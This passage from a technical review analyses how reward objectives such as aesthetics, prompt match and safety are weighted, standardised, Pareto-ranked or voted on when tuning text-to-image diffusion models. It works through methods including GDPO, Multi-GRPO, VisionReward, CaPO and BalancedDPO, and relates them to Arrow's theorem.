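so the influence of an objective depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. In the example the standard deviations are 0.66 for beauty and 0.34 for safety. "Equal" weights therefore give beauty nearly twice the influence. The imbalance can be much larger with real scorers. Published averages range over about 2.5 points on the LAION aesthetic predictor but only about 0.12 on HPSv2, so HPSv2 would hardly matter in a plain sum of the two.

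Standardising first gives both objectives the same spread. Image A then gets −1.11 for beauty and 0.78 for safety, B gets −0.20 and 0.63, and C gets 1.31 and −1.41. B has the highest total. Subtracting the mean lowers every image's total by the same amount, so only dividing by the standard deviation affects the ranking. The ranking is the same as when the raw scores are added with a safety weight of 1.93. B wins with any safety weight between 1.43 and 12, while C wins below that range and A wins above it.

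### Standardisation is a value judgement too

Suppose the three safety scores are instead 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, with the same aesthetic scores as before. All three images are safe, so the sensible choice is C, the most beautiful. But the standard deviation of the safety scores is now only 0.008, and dividing each score's difference from the mean by it gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The totals become 0.11 for A, −0.20 for B and 0.09 for C. A, the plainest image, wins because of a 0.02 difference in safety that may just be classifier error. A point of safety is now worth 81 points of beauty, up from 1.93 in the first set of images.

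Standardisation replaces an accidental exchange rate with a rule that typical differences on every objective matter equally. That rule is reasonable when the differences are similarly important, which can't be determined from the scores. A developer can avoid the jump from 1.93 to 81 by computing the standard deviations once, over a large collection of images, and using them for every prompt. The exchange rate then depends on the collection. If few of its images are unsafe, safety scores vary little and each point of safety counts for more.

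With two images per prompt, as in D3PO, standardising within the pair doesn't work, because the higher score becomes 1 and the lower one −1, whatever the gap. If one image is more beautiful and the other safer, both totals are zero.

Overlap between scorers also adds hidden weight. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. If each correlates 0.8 with the other two, the sum of their standardised scores has a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 1.7 if they were uncorrelated and 1 for a single standardised safety score.

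### Standardise before or after adding: GDPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language-model method behind Flow-GRPO, generates a group of outputs for each prompt and standardises their scores within the group. Each output's standardised score, called its advantage, determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it. With several objectives, developers have usually added the scores and then standardised the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that adding before standardising discards useful information.

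In their example, two answers to one question are each scored 0 or 1 on two objectives, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) standardises each objective's scores before adding them. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from adding the scores first and then standardising the totals.

| Totals of the two answers | Add, then standardise (GRPO) | Standardise, then add (GDPO) |
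|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

(Their standard deviation divides by one less than the number of answers. The convention in the three-image example would give 1 in place of 0.71.)

GRPO gives an answer the same advantage whether it wins on both objectives or wins on one and ties on the other. GDPO gives an answer that wins on both twice the advantage of one that wins on one and ties on the other. It still treats a pair of answers that meet 0 and 1 objectives the same as a pair that meet 1 and 2, which seems right because the better answer meets one more objective in both pairs.

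In larger groups, GDPO also changes which objective counts for more. Suppose two of four answers meet only objective 1, one meets only objective 2 and one meets neither. Under the convention of the three-image example, GRPO gives the first three answers an advantage of 0.58 each. GDPO gives 0.42 to the two that meet objective 1 and 0.73 to the one that meets objective 2, because success on objective 2 is rarer. If a share $p$ of the answers meets an objective, GDPO multiplies that objective's scores by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 when half of the answers succeed and 4.1 when one in 16 does. It is also 4.1 when 15 in 16 succeed, so GDPO magnifies an objective's scores as much when nearly all answers succeed as when very few do. The same problem arises with the safety scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97.

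One of the paper's illustrations is mistaken. Three answers each have a total score of 1, two from objective 1 and one from objective 2, and Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, the advantages would all be zero. When two scores always add up to the same total, one rises by as much as the other falls, so their standardised values cancel. Breaking the tie requires unequal weights or at least a third objective.

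GDPO then standardises the summed advantages over the whole training batch, which covers many questions, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of objectives. Training sometimes failed without this step.

### How GDPO performed

All the tests used language models. In one, small models learned to call external programs. One score, 0 or 1, was for the format of the output, and another, from −3 to 3, was for the correctness of the calls. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it formatted 76.3% and 80.7% of its outputs correctly. The differences were smaller for a model twice the size, which reached 39.2% accuracy with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO, and formatted 81.6% and 82.2% of its outputs correctly.

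A simpler way to separate "0 and 1" from "0 and 2" is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. Liu and colleagues also tried this, on the smaller model. Accuracy was 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format. The correctness score has six times the range of the format score, so a plain sum favours correctness. But both versions of GRPO use that sum, and one of them learned the format, so this hidden weight can't be the whole explanation.

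In the mathematics test, the models earned one point for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The same model had scored 29.8% before this training, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. In a coding test with three objectives, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers. With two objectives, GDPO had higher pass rates on all four coding benchmarks but slightly more overlong answers on two of them. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore too strong, although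 it holds for the length limit in mathematics.

The same experiments show that stated weights can have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, hoping that the model would put correctness first. On AIME, the share of overlong answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the length weight fell to 0.25. They attribute this to how easy it is to shorten an answer. With equal weights, the smallest model reached the full length score within about 100 steps under both methods.

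For GRPO there is also an arithmetical reason. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, they differ only in length, and standardising the total restores the length differences to full size, whatever the weight on length. GDPO applies its weights after standardising, so they don't cancel out, but it also responded weakly, which suggests that difficulty itself matters.

Giving the length point only to correct answers did work. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the easy objective's weight also had the expected effect once that objective depended on the hard one.

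### The same change for images: Multi-GRPO

Lyu and colleagues applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used 17,641 prompts for training and 914 for testing, each describing a picture that contains particular words in a particular colour. Three programs score each image. The first reads the words in the image and measures how close they are to the requested ones. The second, a model that answers questions about pictures, gives the probability that the text has the right colour. The third, PickScore, scores general quality.

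The baseline, Flow-GRPO, added the three scores with a weight of 1 each. PickScore averages around 22, so Lyu and colleagues first divided it by 26 to bring it near the others' range. This made the averages similar but not the spreads. A one-point gain in PickScore then adds only 0.04 to the sum, while correcting badly garbled text can add more than 0.5, so PickScore had little influence despite its equal weight.

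Multi-GRPO standardises each score within the group and then averages the three. A variant adds them instead.

| Training | Text colour | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO, average | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, sum | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

The averaged version raised PickScore by 1.07 points, three times as much as Flow-GRPO, and lost only 0.005 in text accuracy. This would be expected if the plain sum had been suppressing PickScore.

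But Multi-GRPO also lets several denoising paths branch off from shared early steps, and evaluates each early step by the average score of the images that descend from it. Even with one objective, this branching raised PickScore on FLUX.1-dev to 24.24, compared with 23.65 for Flow-GRPO. When Lyu and colleagues tested the branching without separate standardisation, PickScore improved only modestly. Adding separate standardisation raised it further, so the standardisation seems to account for much of the difference.

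Averaging the three standardised scores instead of adding them keeps the balance between the objectives but weakens all of them against the penalty for leaving the reference model, so comparisons between methods can also reflect the strength of the signal. If the three scores are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 0.58 and their sum has one of 1.73, while the standard deviation of Flow-GRPO's advantage is always 1. The averaged version beat the Flow-GRPO baseline on PickScore despite its weaker signal, which strengthens the case for standardising each score separately. Some of the sum's further improvement probably comes from its stronger signal.

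These figures all come from the programs that supplied the training scores. They show that standardising each objective separately raises the scores more evenly, but these experiments did not test whether people prefer the resulting pictures.

### Weights set by hand

Standardisation makes the scores comparable in spread, but someone still has to decide how much each objective should count. The simplest way is to choose the weights by hand, as Lyu and colleagues did by setting them all to 1. This needs no human labels beyond those used to train the scorers, but few people could say in advance how much predicted beauty they would trade for 0.1 of safety probability. Developers can try several settings, but each one means training another generator, and the length experiment shows that the results may hardly change until the weight is quite far from its starting value.

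### Weights fitted to people's choices

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights from preference pairs. It breaks image quality into 61 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the main subject is prominent or the hands are free of serious errors. Annotators gave 3 million answers for 48,000 images, and a model that accepts both images and text learned from these answers to judge new images on the same questions. VQAScore, rather than these questions, measures how well an image matches its prompt.

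Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0. If $\Delta x_i$ is the difference between two images' answers to question $i$, the probability that people prefer the first image is

$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. Logistic regression finds the weights that make people's choices most probable. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to 44,000 pairs and reset negative ones to zero during fitting, because "yes" is the better answer to every question.

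Fitting removes the problem of units. If a score is multiplied by 100, the fitted weight simply becomes 100 times smaller. The weights are also easy to inspect:

| Question about the image | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Does it show what the prompt asks for? | 2.354 |
| Is it not empty? | 0.583 |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.211 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 |
| Does it avoid serious harmfulness? | 0.015 |
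| Does it avoid obvious harmfulness? | 0.012 |
| Is it harmless? | 0 |
| Is it completely safe? | 0 |

An image that passes all four safety questions scores only 0.027 higher than one that fails them all. Other things being equal, the model predicts that people would choose the safe image 50.7% of the time. A difference of about 0.012 in prompt match, on a scale from 0 to 1, cancels the safety advantage.

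A regression can learn a weight only for something that differs between the images in its pairs. In VisionReward's separate version for video, all four safety questions have zero weight and zero correlation with preference, most likely because hardly any pair contained one safe and one unsafe video. For images, the correlations are between 0.09 and 0.12, so safe images won slightly more often, but the weights on other questions may already account for this. The weights describe which image people chose in an ordinary collection of pairs. They don't show that people don't mind harmful pictures, and they are a poor guide to how much a rare but serious fault should count.

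The weighted sum predicts people's choices about as well as the established scorers. It matched people's choices on 81.7% of pairs from HPDv2, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, which was trained on that dataset. On a new set of pairs without ties, it reached 59.5%, with PickScore next at 57.6%. Most of the human work went into the 3 million answers, and fitting the weights takes relatively few labels. Accuracy on the HPDv2 test was 77.6% with 200 training pairs and levelled off at 81.3% with 4,000.

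When Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to tune generators, they kept only pairs in which one image scored at least as high as the other on every broad dimension, rather than selecting pairs by total score alone. The weights could therefore let a higher score on one question offset a lower score on another only if both questions belonged to the same dimension.

### Fitting weights with 256 pairs

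Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, let a language model write the questions as well. Gemini 3 Flash looks at a preference pair, explains why people might have chosen the winner, and turns the explanation into general rules. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judges whether an image satisfies each rule, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the image's score on that rule. The weights minimise

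$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j^{(i)}\Big)$$

where $\Delta s_j^{(i)}$ is the winner's score on rule $j$ minus the loser's, in pair $i$. The second part is the usual loss for preference pairs. The first part charges for every weight in proportion to its size, which drives the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. The program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that it still ranks wrongly, has Gemini propose new rules for them and repeats the process for ten rounds.

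This penalty on large weights makes the scores' scales matter again. Suppose the judge's answers range from 0.90 to 0.95 on one rule and from 0.1 to 0.9 on another, and both rules predict people's choices equally well. The first rule needs a weight 16 times as large to have the same effect, so the penalty is much more likely to remove it. Standardising the scores before fitting would prevent this.

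Kao and colleagues fitted the weights to only 256 human choices, but they also used a reward model to help select the pairs for those choices, and further human choices to decide which round's rules to keep. On MMRB2, a benchmark of expert choices that supplied none of the training pairs, the rules predicted 62.5% of choices, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test pairs, HPSv3 did better, with 74.0% compared with 63.9% for the rules. The paper contrasts the 62.5% with 26.5% for the same judge without rules, but the 26.5% was calculated by counting every tie as an error, and it rises to 58.0% with half credit for ties.

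The weighting contributed only part of the improvement. An earlier rule-writing method with equal weights scored 59.1%, and fitting positive weights raised this to 60.1%. Additional rounds, rules drawn from difficult pairs and a more varied starting set raised it to 62.5%.

Kao and colleagues also used the weighted sum to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. For each of 20 prompts, thirty graduate students then saw four images, one from the untuned generator and one each from versions tuned on a conventional reward model, the earlier rule-writing method and AutoRubric-T2I. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The paper's 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, assumes that all 600 votes are independent, so with only 20 prompts the true uncertainty is larger. Still, the result is direct evidence that people liked the images from a generator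 tuned on a fitted weighted sum, which the GDPO and Multi-GRPO experiments don't provide.

The fitted weights depend on whose choices they are fitted to. The rule with the largest weight favours realistic, sophisticated lighting when the pairs come from HPSv3's dataset, and a single unified subject over a collage of fragments when they come from Pick-a-Pic. One of the HPSv3 rules puts composition and atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts when the picture looks much better, which would not suit someone ordering a poster with three apples and a slogan. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the relative importance of the rules may shift for unusual prompts, and suggest refitting the weights on a small sample of such prompts. None of the four rule sets they publish contains a rule about safety, although the instructions to Gemini list it as a point to consider.

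### Weights left to the user

Fitted weights give everyone the same compromise. Another approach lets each user choose the weights when making an image, without retraining the generator. Much of this work began with *Rewarded Soups* (2023), which tunes a separate copy of one starting model on each objective, then averages the copies' parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) in whatever proportions the user wants.

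The formula for the best generator under a penalty of strength $\beta$ shows why one might expect mixing to work. If $p_k$ is the best generator for objective $k$ alone and the proportions $\lambda_k$ add up to one, then

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\prod_k\left(\frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)^{\lambda_k} \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{\sum_k \lambda_k s_k(x)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the best generator for the weighted sum, so the separately tuned generators contain all the information needed for any choice of weights. Averaging their parameters only approximates this calculation, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) follows the formula more closely, though still approximately, by blending the tuned generators' denoising processes while they make the image. *ParetoSlider* (2026) trains a single generator that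 takes the weights as an extra input, so the user can adjust them as easily as the prompt.

The user sets the weights in all of these methods, so none of them needs human labels for this, though any labels the scorers rely on are still necessary. The formula uses the scores $s_k$ in their own units, so their scales still act as hidden weights. Putting a slider halfway between beauty and safety doesn't give them equal influence unless their spreads are similar. But a user who sees the result can move the slider again, a form of human judgement that weights fixed in advance don't allow.

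### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Some compromises can't be reached with any choice of weights. If we plot each image as a point, with beauty on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The image with the highest weighted sum is the last point this line touches as it slides towards more beauty and more safety.

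The images worth considering are those that no other image dominates, and they form the frontier. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Where the frontier bulges outwards, each image on it has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. Where the frontier curves inwards, an image to one side of the dent always has a higher weighted sum than the images in it, whatever the weights.

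The three images show this with one change. Suppose B's safety score is 0.60 instead of 0.90. B is still more beautiful than A and safer than C, so neither dominates it. With a weight of 1 on beauty and $w$ on safety, B beats C only if

$$5.8 + 0.60w > 6.8 + 0.20w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > 2.5$$

and it beats A only if

$$5.8 + 0.60w > 5.2 + 0.95w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 1.71$$

No number satisfies both conditions. On the plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which is at a safety of 0.67 at B's level of beauty. With its original safety of 0.90, B was above the line, and a wide range of weights selected it. Standardising doesn't help, because stretching or shrinking an axis keeps the line straight and B below it.

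A point on the line between A and C gives the average scores of a generator that makes A some of the time and C the rest. If it makes A 62.5% of the time, it averages 5.8 for beauty and 0.67 for safety, which beats B on safety at the same beauty. If only averages matter, rejecting B, as the weighted sum does, is correct. But more than a third of the people using that generator would receive an image with a safety score of 0.20, while a generator that always made B would give everyone an image that scores 0.60.

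Combining the scores without adding them can select B. One such rule standardises the scores and picks the image whose lower score is highest. The lower scores are −1.11 for A, −0.20 for B and −1.25 for C. Pareto ranking, which orders images by dominance instead of adding their scores, would place all three in the top group.

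## Ranking images on several objectives without adding them

Dominance lets a program rank some images without anyone choosing weights. An image that dominates another has the higher total under every set of positive weights. Dominance also depends only on the order of the images on each objective, so the units of the scores don't matter.

### Sorting by dominance

Suppose a generator makes six images for one prompt, with these invented scores.

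| Image | Beauty | Prompt match | Dominated by | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.55 | none | first |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 1 | second |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.80 | none | first |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.70 | 3 | second |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.90 | none | first |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 3, 4 and 5 | third |

Non-dominated sorting compares every image with every other and puts those that none dominates in the first group, the upper frontier. It then repeats this on the remaining images. With images 1, 3 and 5 removed, nothing dominates 2 or 4, so they form the second group. Image 4 still dominates 6, which goes into the third. To find the worst images, the program reverses the sign of every score and finds the first group again. This group is the lower frontier, the images that dominate no others, here 2 and 6. Checking all 32,640 pairs in a batch of 256 images takes almost no time compared with making the images.

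The image with the highest score on any one objective is always on the upper frontier, however bad it is otherwise. Image 1 would stay there even with a prompt match of 0.05. Dominance therefore doesn't protect against an image that gets an absurdly high score from one faulty scorer.

### When few images dominate others

If $K$ scores are unrelated and never tie, the probability that one of two images dominates the other is

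$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}}$$

If the scores are unrelated, the chance that one of two images dominates the other is 50% for two objectives, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. In a group of 16 images, the upper frontier then contains an average of 3.4 images with two scores, 6.5 with three and 9.5 with four. Dominance is more common when scores rise together and rarer when they conflict. If every gain in beauty lowers prompt match, no image dominates any other, so the whole group is on the frontier.

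A method based on dominance needs a way to handle the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. VisionReward dropped them when tuning generators. This is safe, but with four unrelated objectives it discards seven pairs in eight. The discarded pairs are exactly those that involve a trade-off, so tuning gives the generator no information about how people would settle one.

### Parrot: learning only from the frontier

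*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) used dominance to decide which images a generator learns from. It scored images on four objectives. The aesthetic predictor VILA scored beauty, a network trained on Pick-a-Pic choices scored general preference, CLIP scored prompt match, and a classifier estimated how likely the image was to evoke positive emotions.

For each objective in turn, a language model adds detail to the prompt, and the program puts a marker for that objective in front of it. The generator makes a batch of images, all four scorers grade them, and the program finds the upper frontier. Images off the frontier get a reward of zero. The program uses the images on the frontier to update the generator through the usual reinforcement learning formula, with each image's score on the marked objective as its reward. The language model learns from the same rewards. When a user later asks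 for a picture, the program puts all four markers in front of the prompt.

Parrot uses dominance only to decide which images count. Each image on the frontier then has influence in proportion to its raw score, so the sizes of the scores still matter. In batches of 256, about 20% to 30% of images were on the frontier. If the four scores were unrelated, about 17% would be, so the objectives probably conflict somewhat.

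The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,632 prompts, with 32 images for each. The weighted-sum baseline was DPOK with equal weights.

| Version | Prompt match | Beauty | Preference score | Positive emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| DPOK, weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Parrot, image generator only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
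| Parrot, complete | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

The version that tuned only the image generator improved on all four objectives. The complete system's prompt-match score fell 28%, because the score compares the image with the user's original prompt and the language model had added to that prompt. The weighted sum hardly changed any score, which may reflect how DPOK trains as much as the decision to add scores. The training curves are better evidence against adding scores, because the beauty score rose while the emotion score fell with a weighted sum, whereas all four scores rose with Parrot.

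For each of 100 prompts, 20 paid raters saw one image from each of five systems and picked the best on each of four questions. They chose Parrot's images more often than those of the untuned generator, DPOK or Promptist, an earlier method that rewrites prompts. They did so even on the question about matching the text, although CLIP had scored the complete system well below the untuned generator on that measure. Either CLIP scored the added detail too low, or the raters let an attractive picture sway their answer. The study supports Parrot as a whole, but it did not test whether selecting by dominance was the reason people preferred its images.

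### CaPO: win rates and two frontiers

CaPO, short for Calibrated Preference Optimization, uses bad images as well as good ones. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, start by having the untuned generator make 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. Three scorers grade them: MPS for general preference, VQAScore for prompt match and VILA for beauty. The program then replaces each raw score $R(x_i)$ with an estimated win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

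$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(R(x_i)-R(x_j)\big)$$

Every objective now runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an average image. The conversion assumes Bradley–Terry scores, but VQAScore, which measures prompt match, is a probability. For that scorer, the method sets the chance that an image scoring $s$ beats one scoring $s'$ to $s^\alpha/(s^\alpha+s'^\alpha)$, with $\alpha=1$. An image scoring 0.9 then beats one scoring 0.6 in 60% of cases. With $\alpha=3$ the figure would be 77%, so the choice of exponent implicitly weights prompt match.

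Next, the program finds the upper and lower frontiers and removes images that appear on both, as image 1 would if image 2 did not exist. It draws one image $x^+$ from the upper frontier and one image $x^-$ from the lower, and training minimises

$$\Big(\bar R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x^+) - \bar R_{\mathrm{ca}}(x^-) - \beta\,\big[d(x^+) - d(x^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\bar R_{\mathrm{ca}}$ is the average win rate over the three objectives and $d$ is the tuned generator's improvement over the reference model at predicting the noise in an image. The target is a finite gap, as in IPO, but it is larger for pairs that differ more.

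Swapping $x^+$ and $x^-$ does not change this loss. The frontiers therefore determine only which pairs the generator trains on, and the average win rate determines which image it should favour. The image from the upper frontier can have the lower average. In the six-image example, image 5 is on the upper frontier and image 2 on the lower, but neither dominates the other. Image 5 has win rates of 0.36 for beauty and 0.59 for match, averaging 0.47. Image 2 has 0.66 and 0.42, averaging 0.54, so CaPO would train the generator towards image 2. CaPO therefore still adds the objectives together, after converting them to a common scale.

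The paper compares drawing pairs from the frontiers with picking the images that have the highest and lowest sums of win rates. It also tests merging three generators, each tuned on one objective. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the tuned generator's images above the untuned one's.

| Generator | Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | sum of win rates | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
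| SDXL | merged generators | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| SDXL | frontiers | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | sum of win rates | 57.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | merged generators | 59.4% | 54.9% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | frontiers | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

The frontiers mainly improved beauty, especially on the second generator, and raised prompt match by only one or two points. Training on several objectives does seem to limit the damage that training on one can cause. SDXL trained on VILA scores alone with a DPO loss won 81.8% of comparisons on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAScore. CaPO also raised the GenEval score, which was not used in training, from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

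Human raters saw much smaller improvements. In each comparison, five raters judged each of 200 image pairs. They preferred CaPO to plain SDXL 54.5% of the time, to plain Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 53.5% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO 52.0% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 3 points even if every vote is independent, so the lead over Diffusion-DPO could be chance. The raters did not compare the frontiers with the sum.

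### POCA: keeping the best and the worst

In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply both frontiers to generators that write text inside pictures. Making the lettering accurate tends to make the rest of the image worse. Of the 100 samples they inspected from ordinary GRPO training, 50 had conflicting rewards, such as a high score for legible text and a low one for prompt match.

POCA makes a group of images for one prompt, scores them on text accuracy, prompt match and beauty, and finds the upper and lower frontiers. Images on neither frontier get an advantage of zero, so they have no effect. The upper frontier is meant to supply examples to imitate and the lower frontier examples to avoid, which Parrot lacks. But the published update uses GRPO's advantages for the remaining images, so sorting doesn't guarantee that every image on the upper frontier gets a positive advantage.

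The sorting may also remove few images from a small group. With three unrelated scores and 16 images, each frontier has 6.5 images on average, so together the frontiers usually cover more than half of the group. The images with the sharpest conflicts, such as one with perfect lettering and the worst composition, are always kept because they are best on one objective and worst on another.

The other half of POCA chooses the prompts. It ranks them by how accurately the current generator writes the requested text, then shifts from easy prompts toward harder ones. In the first of three stages, 60% of prompts come from the easy group and 10% from the hard group. In the last stage, 10% are easy and 30% are hard. The paper reports higher CLIP scores, higher HPS scores and more sentences written correctly. These are all automatic measures, and the order of the prompts may account for part of the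 improvement.

### BalancedDPO: letting the scorers vote

A majority vote picks a winner in far more pairs than dominance does. *BALANCEDDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic and ignores the users' choices. PickScore, HPS, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor each count as one vote for the image they score higher, and the image with more votes becomes the winner in an ordinary DPO loss. Every 100 training steps, the current generator replaces the reference model, so the penalty for moving away from the reference no longer ties the generator to the original model.

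With four scorers voting, a pair can tie, and 37.5% of pairs would if the scorers were unrelated. The paper's formula gives a tied pair no effect on training, though the accompanying text counts it as a win for the second image. The scorers are related through CLIP, so a bias they share can decide the vote. The vote also ignores margins, so an image wins if three scorers rate it slightly higher, even if the fourth rates it far lower.

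The table shows how often versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 outscored the untuned generator on Pick-a-Pic prompts. For each prompt and scorer, Tamboli and colleagues compared the best of five images from each generator.

| Training | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, human labels | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Raw scores added | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
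| Normalised scores added | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Majority vote, fixed reference model | 63.0% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 53.9% |

Voting beat both kinds of sum on every scorer, with the largest margin on CLIP. But when the reference model was fixed, voting did worse than Diffusion-DPO on HPS and PickScore, although the paper states that this version still outperforms Diffusion-DPO. The labels alone therefore don't explain the result. The win rates also don't show how small some changes are. The average PickScore rose from 0.1897 to 0.1899, while the scores of individual images from the untuned generator had a standard deviation of 0.0086.

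The scorers used for voting also produced the results in the table, so the table can't show whether people would prefer the images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that Parrot, CaPO and voting often need extra components or extensive relabelling.

### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority votes can contradict one another when a prompt has three or more images. Take these three, again with invented scores.

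| Image | Beauty | Prompt match | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Y | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Z | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Ranking images by majority vote across objectives can produce a cycle with no best image. Suppose image X beats Y on beauty and safety, Y beats Z on beauty and prompt match, and Z beats X on prompt match and safety, each by two votes to one. If a DPO dataset includes all three pairs, the best fit is to score all three images equally. With three unrelated scorers, one in 18 sets of three images forms such a cycle.

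Tamboli and colleagues' CLIP results appear to contain a cycle too, if each prompt is treated as a voter. The untuned generator beat the one trained on normalised sums on 57.5% of prompts. The one trained on normalised sums beat Diffusion-DPO on 60.5%, and Diffusion-DPO beat the untuned generator on 57.2%. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the three generators can't be ranked by these win rates.

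The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet four conditions together when there are at least three images and at least two scorers, each supplying only a ranking. First, the rule must produce a complete overall ranking without cycles, whatever the scorers' rankings are. Second, if every scorer puts one image above another, the overall ranking must do the same. Third, the overall order of two images must depend only on how the scorers order those two, so adding or removing a third image can't change it. Fourth, no scorer can be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

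Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, and training on a single score makes that scorer a dictator. Non-dominated sorting ranks all the images, with ties, but a third image can change the order of two others. In the six-image example, images 2 and 6 would tie without image 4, but image 4 dominates image 6 and so puts it in a worse group. With majority voting, as Tamboli and colleagues note, the order of two images doesn't depend on a third. Majority voting also respects unanimity and has no dictator, so Arrow's theorem implies that it can't always avoid cycles.

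The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum because the sum uses more than rankings. Each image gets one total from its own scores, so cycles are impossible and other images don't affect how two images compare. But the sum needs a common scale, and the units of each objective act as hidden weights. X has the highest total on the raw scores, but Z does if match and safety are expressed as percentages. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even when the sizes of gaps within each objective are known, unless gaps on different objectives can also be compared.

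CaPO uses win rates to try to put the objectives on a common scale, with the probability of winning as the unit. Someone still has to choose whether a 60% chance of winning on beauty is worth as much as a 60% chance of winning on match. Because CaPO measures win rates within a group of images, a third image can also affect how two others compare.

### When the preferred image is worse on one objective

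Every method that chooses one winner per pair will choose some winners that are worse on an objective. Suppose a beautiful picture that misses part of the prompt beats a plain one that shows everything. DPO makes the beautiful picture more probable and the plain one less so, because the label doesn't record that the winner is more beautiful but matches the prompt less well. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* that DPO therefore forces the generator to unlearn prompt match on such pairs.

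This is true of a single pair, but many human choices together can correct it. Suppose people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which winning on beauty adds 2 to an image's lead in score and winning on match adds 1, while losing subtracts the same amounts. An image that wins on both leads by 3, and people choose it 95% of the time. An image that wins on beauty but loses on match leads by 1, and people choose it 73% of the time. Only a positive weight on match fits both percentages, even though the image with the worse match usually wins when the two objectives conflict.

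A program that labels pairs by total score would always pick the more beautiful image in both cases. Beauty alone then explains every label, and the data contain no evidence that match matters. The conflict that Jang and colleagues describe should therefore do more harm when computed scores replace people.

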